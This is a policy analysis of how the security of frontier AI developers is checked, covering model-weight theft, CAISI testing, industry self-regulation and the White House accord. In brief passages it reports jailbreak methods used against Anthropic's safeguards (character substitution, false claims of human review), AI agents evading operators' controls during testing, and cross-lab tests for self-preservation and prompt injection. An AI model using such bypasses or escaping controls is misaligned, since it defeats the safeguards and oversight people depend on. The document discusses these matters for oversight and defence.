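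Neither grading tested the companies' actual security. Nobody tried to steal a model, read access logs or interviewed guards, and the index has no indicator devoted to protecting weights. A poor grade doesn't rule out excellent security that a company prefers not to describe, and a company with a good grade could be breaking its promises. The gradings are most useful for showing which commitments outsiders could hold a company to, and there are currently few of them.

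### One control: who can copy the weights

Limiting who can copy the weights is one of the most basic protections against theft, and most of the texts address it. Anthropic's October 2024 plan, which remains on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), is unusually concrete for a company document, though the company called it non-binding.

| Text | What it asks for | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
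| British code and European standard | Review access controls and choose suitable ones for models and data | A recent review, and settings that match it |
| NIST catalogue | Two people must approve whichever actions the organisation selects | A list that includes copying weights, and a failed attempt by one person alone |
| Anthropic's 2024 plan | Approval by several people, and temporary access with a stated reason and a hardware security key | Approval records that match the access logs, with no permanent accounts left over |
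| SL5 draft | Two-person approval for operations on weights, one of them from the top vetting tier, plus a physical limit on outgoing data | Vetting records, a measured data rate, and a failed break-in by a skilled team |

The evidence in the last column is harder to collect than it looks. Approval records cover only the copies the system tracks, so an assessor would also have to search for forgotten backups and for administrators who can switch off the logging. A written policy proves very little, but interviews with staff would show whether people work around it when a deadline is close. A failed break-in shows only that one team could not get in with the time and methods it had.

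Anthropic's current policy is harder to test on this point than its 2024 plan. Under the 2024 plan, an assessor could check whether two people had approved every copy. To judge the current policy's "strong argument" that theft won't lead to catastrophe, an assessor has to weigh the model's abilities, the likely thieves and the defences together. That may give a better picture of the danger, but two competent reviewers could easily disagree.

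### Should the guidance stay flexible?

The best reason to keep the guidance flexible is that AI changes quickly. Anthropic revised its policy four times in the five months after version 3.0, while the IAEA's current recommendations on physical protection date from 2011. A detailed rule about AI hardware could be out of date before a committee approved it. It could also suit one company but severely hamper another. A developer that trains each model in one building could work within the SL5 draft's limit on outgoing data much more easily than one that spreads training across several.

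Detailed public rules may also help attackers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), which sets out the company's public goals, omits some details to avoid telling attackers too much about its current defences. This risk justifies keeping certain details confidential, but not withholding them from a trusted assessor. It also doesn't justify keeping secret the class of attacker a company means to withstand.

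The main objection is that flexible promises are easy to withdraw, especially under competition. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it "adjust" its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections, according to the news report *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI (2025)*. Stelling and colleagues warned that when companies measure their risk against one another's, standards can fall across the industry. The Future of Life Institute reported that by mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own. Those pledges covered far more than security, but the retreat from them shows how little a published commitment binds a company once keeping it becomes expensive.

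Flexibility also leaves protection uneven. A thief who would accept any capable model will target the developer with the weakest defences. A shared minimum would help, even if it left the choice of controls to the companies. It could specify the kind of attacker every developer must withstand and the evidence each must show.

Some protections take so long to build that developers have to start before they need them. The SL5 Task Force warns that chip makers need years to add security features and that developers cannot add secure buildings and hardware to their operations at short notice. A developer that promises top-level security once its models require it, but has not started on the buildings or talked to its chip suppliers, will probably be unable to keep that promise.

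## Government experts as invited testers and advisers

Developers' frameworks mostly leave them to judge their own security. Government experts could offer a second opinion, and they have access to intelligence about state attackers that companies lack. But so far, the US government has mainly used its experts to test what AI models can do, not how well developers protect them.

### What CAISI tests

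The main American tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of NIST that the Biden administration created in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. Meta was not among these five companies, although SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) concluded that every major American frontier developer was now taking part.

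The developers give CAISI access to models before and after release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often reduce or remove a model's safeguards first, so that testers can see what it can do without them. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities. By 5 May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. NIST did not break down the total by developer or say how often the tests led to changes.

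SecureWorld reported that testers could get past Anthropic's safeguards by substituting characters or by claiming that a human review had taken place. Anthropic fixed both weaknesses.

CAISI has little money or stability. It has no permanent legal basis and lost two directors in 2026, the first after four days because White House officials objected to his ties to Anthropic. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) by the Associated Press (AP). Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. By then the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because President Trump had ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

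The centre had also stopped publishing its assessments of AI systems. The consultant De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the administration reportedly ordered this in June. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what the testers have found since then, or whether developers acted on it.

The British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, also tests models before release, and its larger budget allows more testing. The British government has much less power over American companies than their own government does, so the institute is more like a visiting team of IAEA experts, who can advise a host but cannot punish it.

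### How little of this concerns the developer's own security

NIST's announcement covers the capabilities and risks of models. It doesn't mention testing whether weights can be stolen, checking how a company vets its staff or inspecting a data centre. The centre's later work on benchmarks has a similar focus. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, which it developed with CAISSI to help agencies judge the risks of using AI models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

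In the same month, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for developers to use when AI agents get around their operators' controls during training or testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* lists steps such as watching for unexpected activity, confirming that agents are contained before they resume work, and notifying the government. These practices are relevant to security because an agent that escapes its controls could also copy data or weights. But the guidance is general, and no government expert visits developers to check whether they follow it.

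One hint of closer work comes from a commentary in Small Wars Journal (2026), which mentions an arrangement between the NSA and Anthropic in which specialists with security clearances help evaluate and harden commercial models for national security use. Even if this is accurate, making a model safe for an intelligence agency to use is a different task from protecting it against theft by spies.

### The framework for early access

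President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to design a voluntary framework through which developers could show the government their most capable models early.

The agencies first had to develop classified benchmarks that measure a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber tasks, and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model is covered, after consulting other officials. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together.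 The 30 days therefore come before the first limited release, which may be well before the public launch.

The order makes this access subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. These requirements are meant to protect a model while officials examine it, and do not address how well the developer guards its own copy. They are still necessary because, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned, gathering sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target.

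An official said in August that the framework was finished (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain's better-funded institute could lose early access to American models.

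### When the government can also stop a release

The order does not authorise "mandatory governmental licensing" of AI models, but this limit applies only to the new framework. A later section leaves the agencies' existing legal powers unchanged, including export control, the power to restrict which goods and technology may go to foreigners.

The government used that power in the summer of 2026. De Mooy writes that an export-control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days. The Congressional Research Service mentions only one model, which it describes as having advanced cyber capabilities. Customers had no warning that a government decision could cut off a supplier they depended on, and De Mooy found no published criteria for such a decision and no defined process for restoring service. The release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was also limited to approved organisations for two weeks.

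Anthropic had agreed to government testing almost two years before the shutdown, so cooperation evidently did not protect it. Nor does the shutdown prove that the government punishes companies that refuse to cooperate, because Anthropic had not refused testing. But the two sides had been in a dispute since at least March, when the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk because it would not relax its limits on autonomous weapons. A federal judge later called that label "Orwellian". This history makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the shutdown was a security decision or a political one.

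The government is also a customer. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, issued on 5 June 2026, directs national security agencies to end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. Agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year. Breaking Defense reported that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos model at the time.

Testing is therefore voluntary in that no law requires it, but developers have reasons to fear the consequences of refusing. De Mooy thinks they have probably calculated that resisting would hurt them more than complying, and Conner describes the system as de facto licensing. The pressure applies to the release of models with dangerous cyber abilities. It could be useful if it were aimed at weak security, but a developer could protect its weights poorly without facing any pressure from the framework, as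 long as its models stayed below the cyber threshold.

### Help that governments are well placed to give

Mitch and colleagues recommended that the US government help developers by sharing intelligence about attackers, providing teams that imitate them, and running background checks on staff. NSPM-11 took up all three. It gave the NSA and several departments 120 days, until early October 2026, to form partnerships with "willing" companies. These partnerships may also include joint research and better protection for data centres. This is the closest the government has come to offering developers something like an advisory mission, but the memorandum doesn't require the government to report what the partnerships do.

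Intelligence agencies may know that a foreign service is targeting AI developers before the developers do. They can brief employees who hold clearances, but those employees need secure rooms for the material and can't share it freely with colleagues. Alternatively, the agencies can write a "tearline", a short unclassified summary that leaves out how they learned about the threat. If they detected a campaign of fraudulent emails, for example, a tearline would let every developer search its own systems for signs of it and report back, even if it found nothing. A lead agency could then combine the results and send more details to the companies that had been hit.

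Earlier government efforts to share information with companies have often disappointed them. One industry expert told Mitch and colleagues that the government sends too much technical data that companies can get themselves, and too little analysis that would help executives decide how much to spend on security. Others complained that too many agencies were involved. A single point of contact would help with that, but analysts would still have to find out what developers need.

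Unlike most commercial testers, government attack teams can use classified intelligence to copy the methods of particular states, and they can spend longer on a test. A CISA team once ran an eight-month exercise against a federal agency, while commercial engagements typically last two or three months. Such a test would suit a developer aiming for SL4, the security level meant to withstand state agencies.

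Developers may not want to let such a team in, because it could see trade secrets and customers' data, and any weakness it found might lead to more government scrutiny. Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with a "purple team" exercise, in which the attackers work openly with the company's defenders. That would build trust, but it is a weaker test of whether the defenders would notice a real attack. Government teams are also short of people, and CISA's team lost staff in early 2025.

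### Vetting one engineer

Background checks show how hard it is to turn such offers into working services. Suppose a developer wants to let an engineer copy model weights and asks the government whether she has links to a foreign intelligence service. Mitch and colleagues describe three ways the government could respond.

The government could investigate an AI developer's employee for a full security clearance. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency would examine her background and then keep monitoring criminal, financial and terrorism records for new warning signs. But only US citizens are eligible, and AI developers rely heavily on researchers born abroad. The agency also has a large backlog.

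A second possibility is a narrower investigation without a clearance. The government would look for particular risks and give its findings to the company, which would decide what access to allow. This could cover foreign nationals, but the agency would need new legal authority and new procedures.

The simplest option is to check her name against security databases and tell the company whether she passed. Port workers already go through a similar check, and CFATS used one for chemical sites until the program lapsed. The government would again need a legal basis, which DHS said it lacked when it rejected voluntary checks on chemical workers.

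Databases contain errors, and a company that receives only a pass-or-fail answer may not learn why the engineer failed or be able to help her challenge the result. California bars employers from asking about criminal convictions on a first job application, so that part of any vetting has to come later in hiring. A pass also proves little about whether someone is careless, short of money or newly recruited by a spy service.

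Despite these limits, checks would be worthwhile for people who can access the weights. If a developer kept that group as small as some of RAND's experts advised, the cost and the backlog would matter much less than if it had its whole workforce checked.

### How this differs from an invited mission

| | IAEA mission | CAISI agreement | Framework under the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The host government asks for a visit | The developer signs a standing agreement | The developer approaches the government, and the NSA's director decides whether the model is covered |
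| Scope | Laws, regulators, sites and computer security, as the host chooses | Models' national security capabilities and risks | Models' cyber capabilities |
| Confidentiality | The host gets the report and decides who else sees it | CAISI published some assessments until mid-2026 | The benchmarks are classified, and agencies share assessments "as appropriate" |
| Follow-up | The host may invite a team back | CAISI can test again after release, but fixes are voluntary | None in the order |

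The host of an IAEA review always receives the findings. Under the order, a developer might not, because the agencies decide how much of an assessment to share. Without the findings, the developer can't challenge the agencies' judgements or fix problems it didn't already know about.

Reviewers' other powers also affect how frank a developer is likely to be. The IAEA doesn't buy a host's products or decide whether it may export them, so the host's officials risk little by admitting weaknesses to IAEA experts. A developer that tells US government experts about a weakness is telling a government that can cancel its contracts and stop its exports. Companies would speak more freely if an agreement barred the experts from passing on what they learn, except in an emergency. Chemical companies trusted their CISA contacts even though those officials could penalise them, which suggests that developers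 might eventually be frank without such a rule, but the CISA officials worked under published standards.

### Secrecy and discretion

There are sound reasons to keep parts of the testing secret. Publishing a detailed cyber benchmark could show attackers which techniques the government considers most dangerous, and developers could train their models to do well on it or to stay just below the threshold. The government also says it wants to avoid "overly burdensome regulation", and informal arrangements are easier to change than law as models improve. According to the Associated Press, some people argue that moving CAISSI's staff closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

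De Mooy accepts that a review before release is reasonable and that some technical details should stay classified, but she objects that the secrecy covers the rules as well as the tests. She points out that export controls have long used published thresholds, such as encryption strength, so companies could work out in advance whether the controls applied to them, even though the government kept its assessment methods secret.

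For AI, De Mooy suggests publishing the kinds of capability that trigger a review. She would use the amount of computing power used in training only as a first screen, alongside tests of what the model can do. A limit on computing power would be easier to apply, and some laws and bills use one, but algorithms keep improving, and further training can add dangerous abilities to a model without taking it over the limit.

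She also wants written reasons for each decision, a right of appeal, and published criteria for choosing the roughly 100 organisations that have early access. If a review runs past its deadline, the developer should be free to release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power. This would stop officials from delaying a release indefinitely without giving a reason. But it could also allow the release of a dangerous model that an understaffed office had not finished testing, so the deadline only makes sense if the government pays for enough testers.

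De Mooy proposes publishing the number of models reviewed each year, the time taken and the outcomes, none of which would reveal test methods. The NSA and CISA have already published more detailed security findings, listing in 2023 the ten most common configuration mistakes their teams had found in large organisations' networks. A similar list for AI developers would show all of them what to fix without identifying those that had invited government testers.

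## AI companies that test one another and plan a common standards body

Frontier AI developers also do some testing and standard-setting together, as nuclear operators and grid companies do. They publish joint technical reports and warn one another about outsiders who try to copy their models. In 2025 two of them tested each other's models, and three developers now want to set up a common standards body. Most of this work concerns how the models behave, with little on how companies guard their weights.

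### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit association, in 2023. *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) reports that every major frontier developer except xAI belonged to it by April 2026. The Forum lists its tasks as identifying good practice and supporting standards, advancing research, and helping industry, government and researchers share information.

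One of its technical reports describes what companies currently do in the fast-changing field of capability assessments, which test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack.

The Forum's members also share information about "distillation", which means training one model on another's answers. A competitor can acquire some of a model's abilities this way without access to its weights. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported, citing unnamed people, that the three companies were using the Forum to detect such attempts. Sharing these warnings is relatively easy because they concern an outsider who may try the same thing on every member. It would be much harder for a company to tell its rivals that its own access controls had failed.

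Thomas points out that the Forum has no legal authority, no compulsory membership and no government oversight.

In autumn 2026 it published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, ways of getting past a model's safeguards. Many developers already have their own scales, so they can disagree about how urgent the same kind of flaw is. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* compares the draft to CVSS, a scale that security teams use for ordinary software flaws.

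The Forum's scale covers jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Each jailbreak gets four scores from zero to three, for how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The first score matters most. A jailbreak that only lets a model knock a website offline gets a zero for that score, because attackers can already pay someone to do this. The four scores combine into a rating from low to critical.

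The scale compares a jailbreak with other tools, so as those tools improve, the same jailbreak could get a lower rating in 2028 than in 2026. This helps in deciding what to fix first, but a falling rating wouldn't show that a developer's safeguards had improved. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

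OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in June and July 2025 and published their results in late August. OpenAI called it the "first major cross-lab exercise in safety and alignment testing", according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up For Research On Hallucinations, Jailbreaking*. The companies aimed to find problems that their own tests might have missed.

Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI* that OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The public could already use all six models. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Share Models for Joint AI Safety Testing*, the companies gave each other only limited access through an API, the interface that outside programs use to send requests to a model.

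According to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*, Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), whistleblowing, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse, among other things. The exchange also covered invented facts and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. The two companies' models differed sharply in how they handled invented facts and when they refused to answer. Both companies found cases in which a sycophantic model reinforced harmful behaviour.

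The results don't show which company's models were safer. Each company used its own test procedures, so the two reports are not directly comparable, as heise online's *Jailbreak or drug lab?* noted. OpenAI also said the assessments were not full-scale threat models. By the time the results came out, ChatGPT was using GPT-5, which was not part of the exchange.

A rival is in some ways a good tester because it knows the technology and has no reason to flatter a competitor. But both companies knew they were about to publish reports on each other's models, which may have made them more polite. Outsiders can't tell how much this affected the reports.

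A company can test a rival's model without reviewing the rival's security practices. OpenAI could learn through an API how Claude answered a dangerous request, but not who at Anthropic could copy Claude's weights.

Both companies wanted to continue the exchange. Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, hoped it would become a "regular practice", according to iAfrica. The companies planned to test more subjects and hoped that Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta would take similar approaches. A regular programme of reciprocal testing for 2026 remains unconfirmed. OpenAI confirmed work on a standards body that September, but the reported plans for it involve third-party testers rather than rivals.

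### From Hassabis's proposal to a private plan

The idea for the standards body came from Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), he called for an American body that the federal government would oversee and industry would mostly fund. He stepped down from running Google's AI work in August but remains DeepMind's chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

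The body would set benchmarks that determine which models count as frontier models. At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body would update its tests frequently, perhaps every quarter, and eventually write some in secret so that developers couldn't tailor their models to them. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among developers.

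Hassabis wrote much less about developers' own security. He proposed that they be "encouraged" to maintain strong internal cybersecurity, vet key staff and follow other good practices, with only the model tests becoming compulsory.

Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body to start work before the end of the year, ideally with a majority of independent board members (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). The White House seemed interested. Three days after he published the essay, Bloomberg reported that officials were reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, would have supervised the new body. It is the only federal agency with explicit legal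 authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory bodies and oversee them, according to Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026).

That version stalled because the draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The chief executives of Meta and Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, had publicly opposed new regulation. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved, according to Li Jia (李佳), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of reporting by The Information. If that is right, the private body could be either a first step towards a supervised one or a substitute for it.

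Hassabis drew attention to his proposal again on 12 September. On 15 September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on his idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies have said little publicly about this private version.

Most of the details about the planned standards body come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information. Its 24 September article, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, reported that the three companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. The body's provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Other outlets repeated these details but don't corroborate them, because they relied on the same article.

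A news aggregator's claim that SAFA formally launched in October is unconfirmed. There was still no confirmed launch by 4 December.

### What SAFA would do

According to Li Jia, SAFA would support third-party testing of models before release and set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents. It would also specify how companies should carry out the voluntary commitments they have made, and approve independent audit firms and individual auditors.

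Approving auditors could improve security the most. A common qualification could require auditors to know how to examine access controls and staff vetting as well as test models. Anthropic's current policy doesn't require its outside reviewers to have any security experience. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, so SAFA may start too late to influence the first appointments.

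The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself, or how it would divide the work with CAISI, the government's testing centre. CAISI already does some of this testing, but some members doubted that it had the resources to keep up with more complex models and wanted to supplement its tests.

Membership was equally unclear. SAFA would set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation, so its members could influence whether their competitors fall under its rules. The sources expected Meta and many developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, to stay outside the first round. The standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough.

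ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House AI adviser, about becoming SAFA's chief executive. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation. The working group had not yet contacted everyone under discussion. People with the right expertise will often have ties to the companies SAFA is meant to judge, so SAFA would need clear rules on conflicts of interest.

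### What FINRA has that SAFA would lack

Hassabis and the three companies used the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as their model. FINRA is a private body that regulates American brokerage firms. Every firm must belong to it to trade securities, and industry fees cover its $1.3 billion budget. FINRA inspects its members and investigates suspected violations. It can fine, suspend or permanently bar a firm, and the firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

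The SEC also controls how FINRA makes its rules. Thomas explains that a minor change takes effect at once, but the SEC has 60 days to reverse it. A major change needs public comment and SEC approval first, which often takes a few months. This process is slower than a company rewriting its own policy but much faster than Congress passing a law. The SEC requires most of FINRA's directors to come from outside the industry.

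| | FINRA | Frontier Model Forum | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for brokerage firms | Voluntary; xAI was outside it in April 2026 | Terms undecided; no law requires it |
| Power to discipline | Fines, suspensions and permanent bars | No legal power over members | Not set out |
| Federal supervision | The SEC approves rules and hears appeals | None | None |

Without legal authority, SAFA could penalize only companies that had agreed to its penalties, and antitrust law might limit those penalties. It could expel a member, but expulsion would do little harm to a company that didn't need to belong. A nuclear operator that INPO suspends may struggle to get insurance, but no AI developer yet needs SAFA's approval to get insurance, sell its models or buy chips. Large customers or insurers could change that by requiring membership.

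Legal powers don't guarantee strict enforcement either. FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted", but it applied the label to none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities litigation firms, used public records to identify at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. Kahn reports that Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to comply.

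FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, while an AI equivalent might have a dozen. Thomas thinks this would make each developer easier to watch but acknowledges that it would also give each one more influence. Expelling a member would also cost such a small body a large share of its fees.

### Who would write the rules

Supporters of an industry body expect it to be fast and expert. It could pay competitive salaries and buy the computing power needed for large tests, which CAISI can hardly do on its small budget. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump who usually opposes technology regulation, thought such a body would be better than direct government control. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed Hassabis's proposal, and Elon Musk called it a good starting point for discussion.

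Hassabis also expects companies to value the prestige of being a "Frontier Lab". But a company would earn that title by building a powerful model, not by protecting it well. Companies may submit their models for testing to gain this prestige, but it gives them little reason to act on a bad result. In the chemical industry, companies could keep the Responsible Care label even if they did little to earn it.

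Smaller competitors fear that the leading companies will write rules to suit themselves. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He said he accepted the need for guardrails but objected to who would write them and whose interests they would protect. Cohere had the lowest score in Stelling and colleagues' comparison of safety frameworks, so strict common rules could force it to change more than most developers. His objection to who writes the rules is still fair, since three of Cohere's largest competitors are designing SAFA.

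Thomas thinks the danger of excluding competitors is smaller than it looks, because frontier models already cost billions of dollars and the added cost of complying with safety rules would not keep many newcomers out. His argument about cost is good, but rules can exclude competitors in other ways. For example, a test could require developers to withdraw a model found to have a flaw, which is impossible once people have downloaded its weights. Hassabis wanted open-source representatives on the board and would have exempted models below the frontier. It is not known whether SAFA will do either.

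Zuckerberg objects to any common oversight and thinks each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products. That would avoid a cartel, but it would leave developers to judge their own security.

A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve much, and told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new institution, according to Li Jia's account. SAFA could prove this critic wrong by publishing standards that its founders don't already meet and reporting which founders fail to meet them.

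### The case for federal supervision

OpenAI itself wants more than voluntary arrangements. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asked for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do, because the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments", according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a federal agency with the power to block a model's release from the start, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio understood the practical case for starting with a voluntary system, but he called for independent audits of whether companies meet the standards and a precise plan for making the system compulsory.

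Thomas, a student at Harvard Law School, proposes turning the Frontier Model Forum into a supervised body like FINRA. Congress would require companies above certain thresholds to join and would create an agency to approve the Forum's rules. For example, if a developer's new model scored above the limit on a test for biological risk, the developer would have to complete further tests before releasing it. If the developer released it anyway, the Forum could suspend the model and fine the developer, and the agency could go to court if the Forum did nothing.

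His main argument is that careful companies would no longer lose out to careless ones, because all would have to follow the same rules. This also applies to security, since strict controls on who can access the weights slow down a company's researchers, and a company can accept that more easily if its competitors must adopt the same controls.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian American think tank, warns that such a body might become private in name only. When Congress set up the system of self-regulating stock exchanges in 1934, the SEC was meant to leave the exchanges in charge and, as one of its early chairmen put it, "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". Gaps emerged in the exchanges' self-regulation, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more control. The US Constitution also limits how much coercive power Congress can give a private body. If a private AI regulator could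 keep a company's product off the market, a public agency would have to supervise the regulator closely, which could bring back the delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

Cato therefore suggests several specialised private bodies, each supervised by an agency that already knows the subject. CISA might supervise the one for cybersecurity, while CAISI would set common minimum requirements. Agencies would keep the power to punish companies or block a release. Having several bodies would prevent any one of them from becoming too powerful, but companies might look for the most lenient supervisor. The plan would also depend on agencies having enough staff, and CISA has already lost most of its chemical security staff.

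*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious proposals for frontier AI legislation that were before Congress by 4 December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Two of them, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would rely on independent organisations to do the checking. Under either act, the government could use SAFA's work on qualifying auditors without leaving the final decision to the companies that set up SAFA.

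## The White House accord and the use of outside assessors

While those bills are pending in Congress, six technology companies have promised the White House that outsiders will check their safeguards. President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Nvidia mainly makes chips, while the other five build frontier models. Microsoft, which lets CAISI test its models, did not sign.

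### Four promises on one page

The accord is one page long. It creates no new regulatory requirements and sets no penalty for breaking a promise, though Trump called it morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The signatories wrote that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

Officials and the companies met again on 3 December and set dates for most of the work, CNA reported.

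| Layer | What each company promised | Date set in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and make sure they don't hack into other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
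| Outside assessment | Work with an independent auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work | Hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Have independent directors receive the reports and make sure that the company acts on them | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

Under these dates, a company can hire its auditor a month before it has minimum standards for the auditor to apply. If the auditor helps write those standards, it will later judge its own work. CNA's report doesn't name any company's auditor or mention any consequence for missing a date.

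The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set common standards. That could cause legal trouble, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits accusing the companies of coordinating to slow AI development.

### Little about theft

In the accord, "cybersecurity" refers to what models might do to others. The extracts quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) list it with biosecurity and chemical threats among the areas where companies should monitor their models. None of the four promises covers who can copy the weights, how a company vets its staff or how it guards research secrets. The December announcement has the same focus, giving the outside auditor the job of monitoring "model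 safety", so a company could keep every promise without its auditor ever examining its protections against theft.

Some of the promised controls would still make it harder for an AI agent to copy the weights out, and the logs of its actions might also help detect a human intruder. But they would do little against a bribed engineer who already has permission to handle the weights.

Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover information security as well as model behaviour. They say at least two frontier developers have already had research-related intellectual property stolen, and think there have probably been many more cases. The signatories could add protection against theft when they meet to set standards, but the accord does not require them to.

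### Who counts as an auditor

The accord does not define who is qualified to assess a developer, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a critical gap. For example, an evaluator might test controls it helped design, or agree to a scope too narrow to cover the main risks. Two companies could both keep the promise with assessments of very different quality.

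Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, as her article discloses. Her proposed remedies include minimum qualifications for assessors, independent quality review and, where appropriate, accreditation. These would probably bring business to firms like hers and keep out some competitors. But she is right that the accord establishes no common auditor and specifies no single testing method. Kumari, who has no such commercial interest, reports the same in the news article *US AI accord*.

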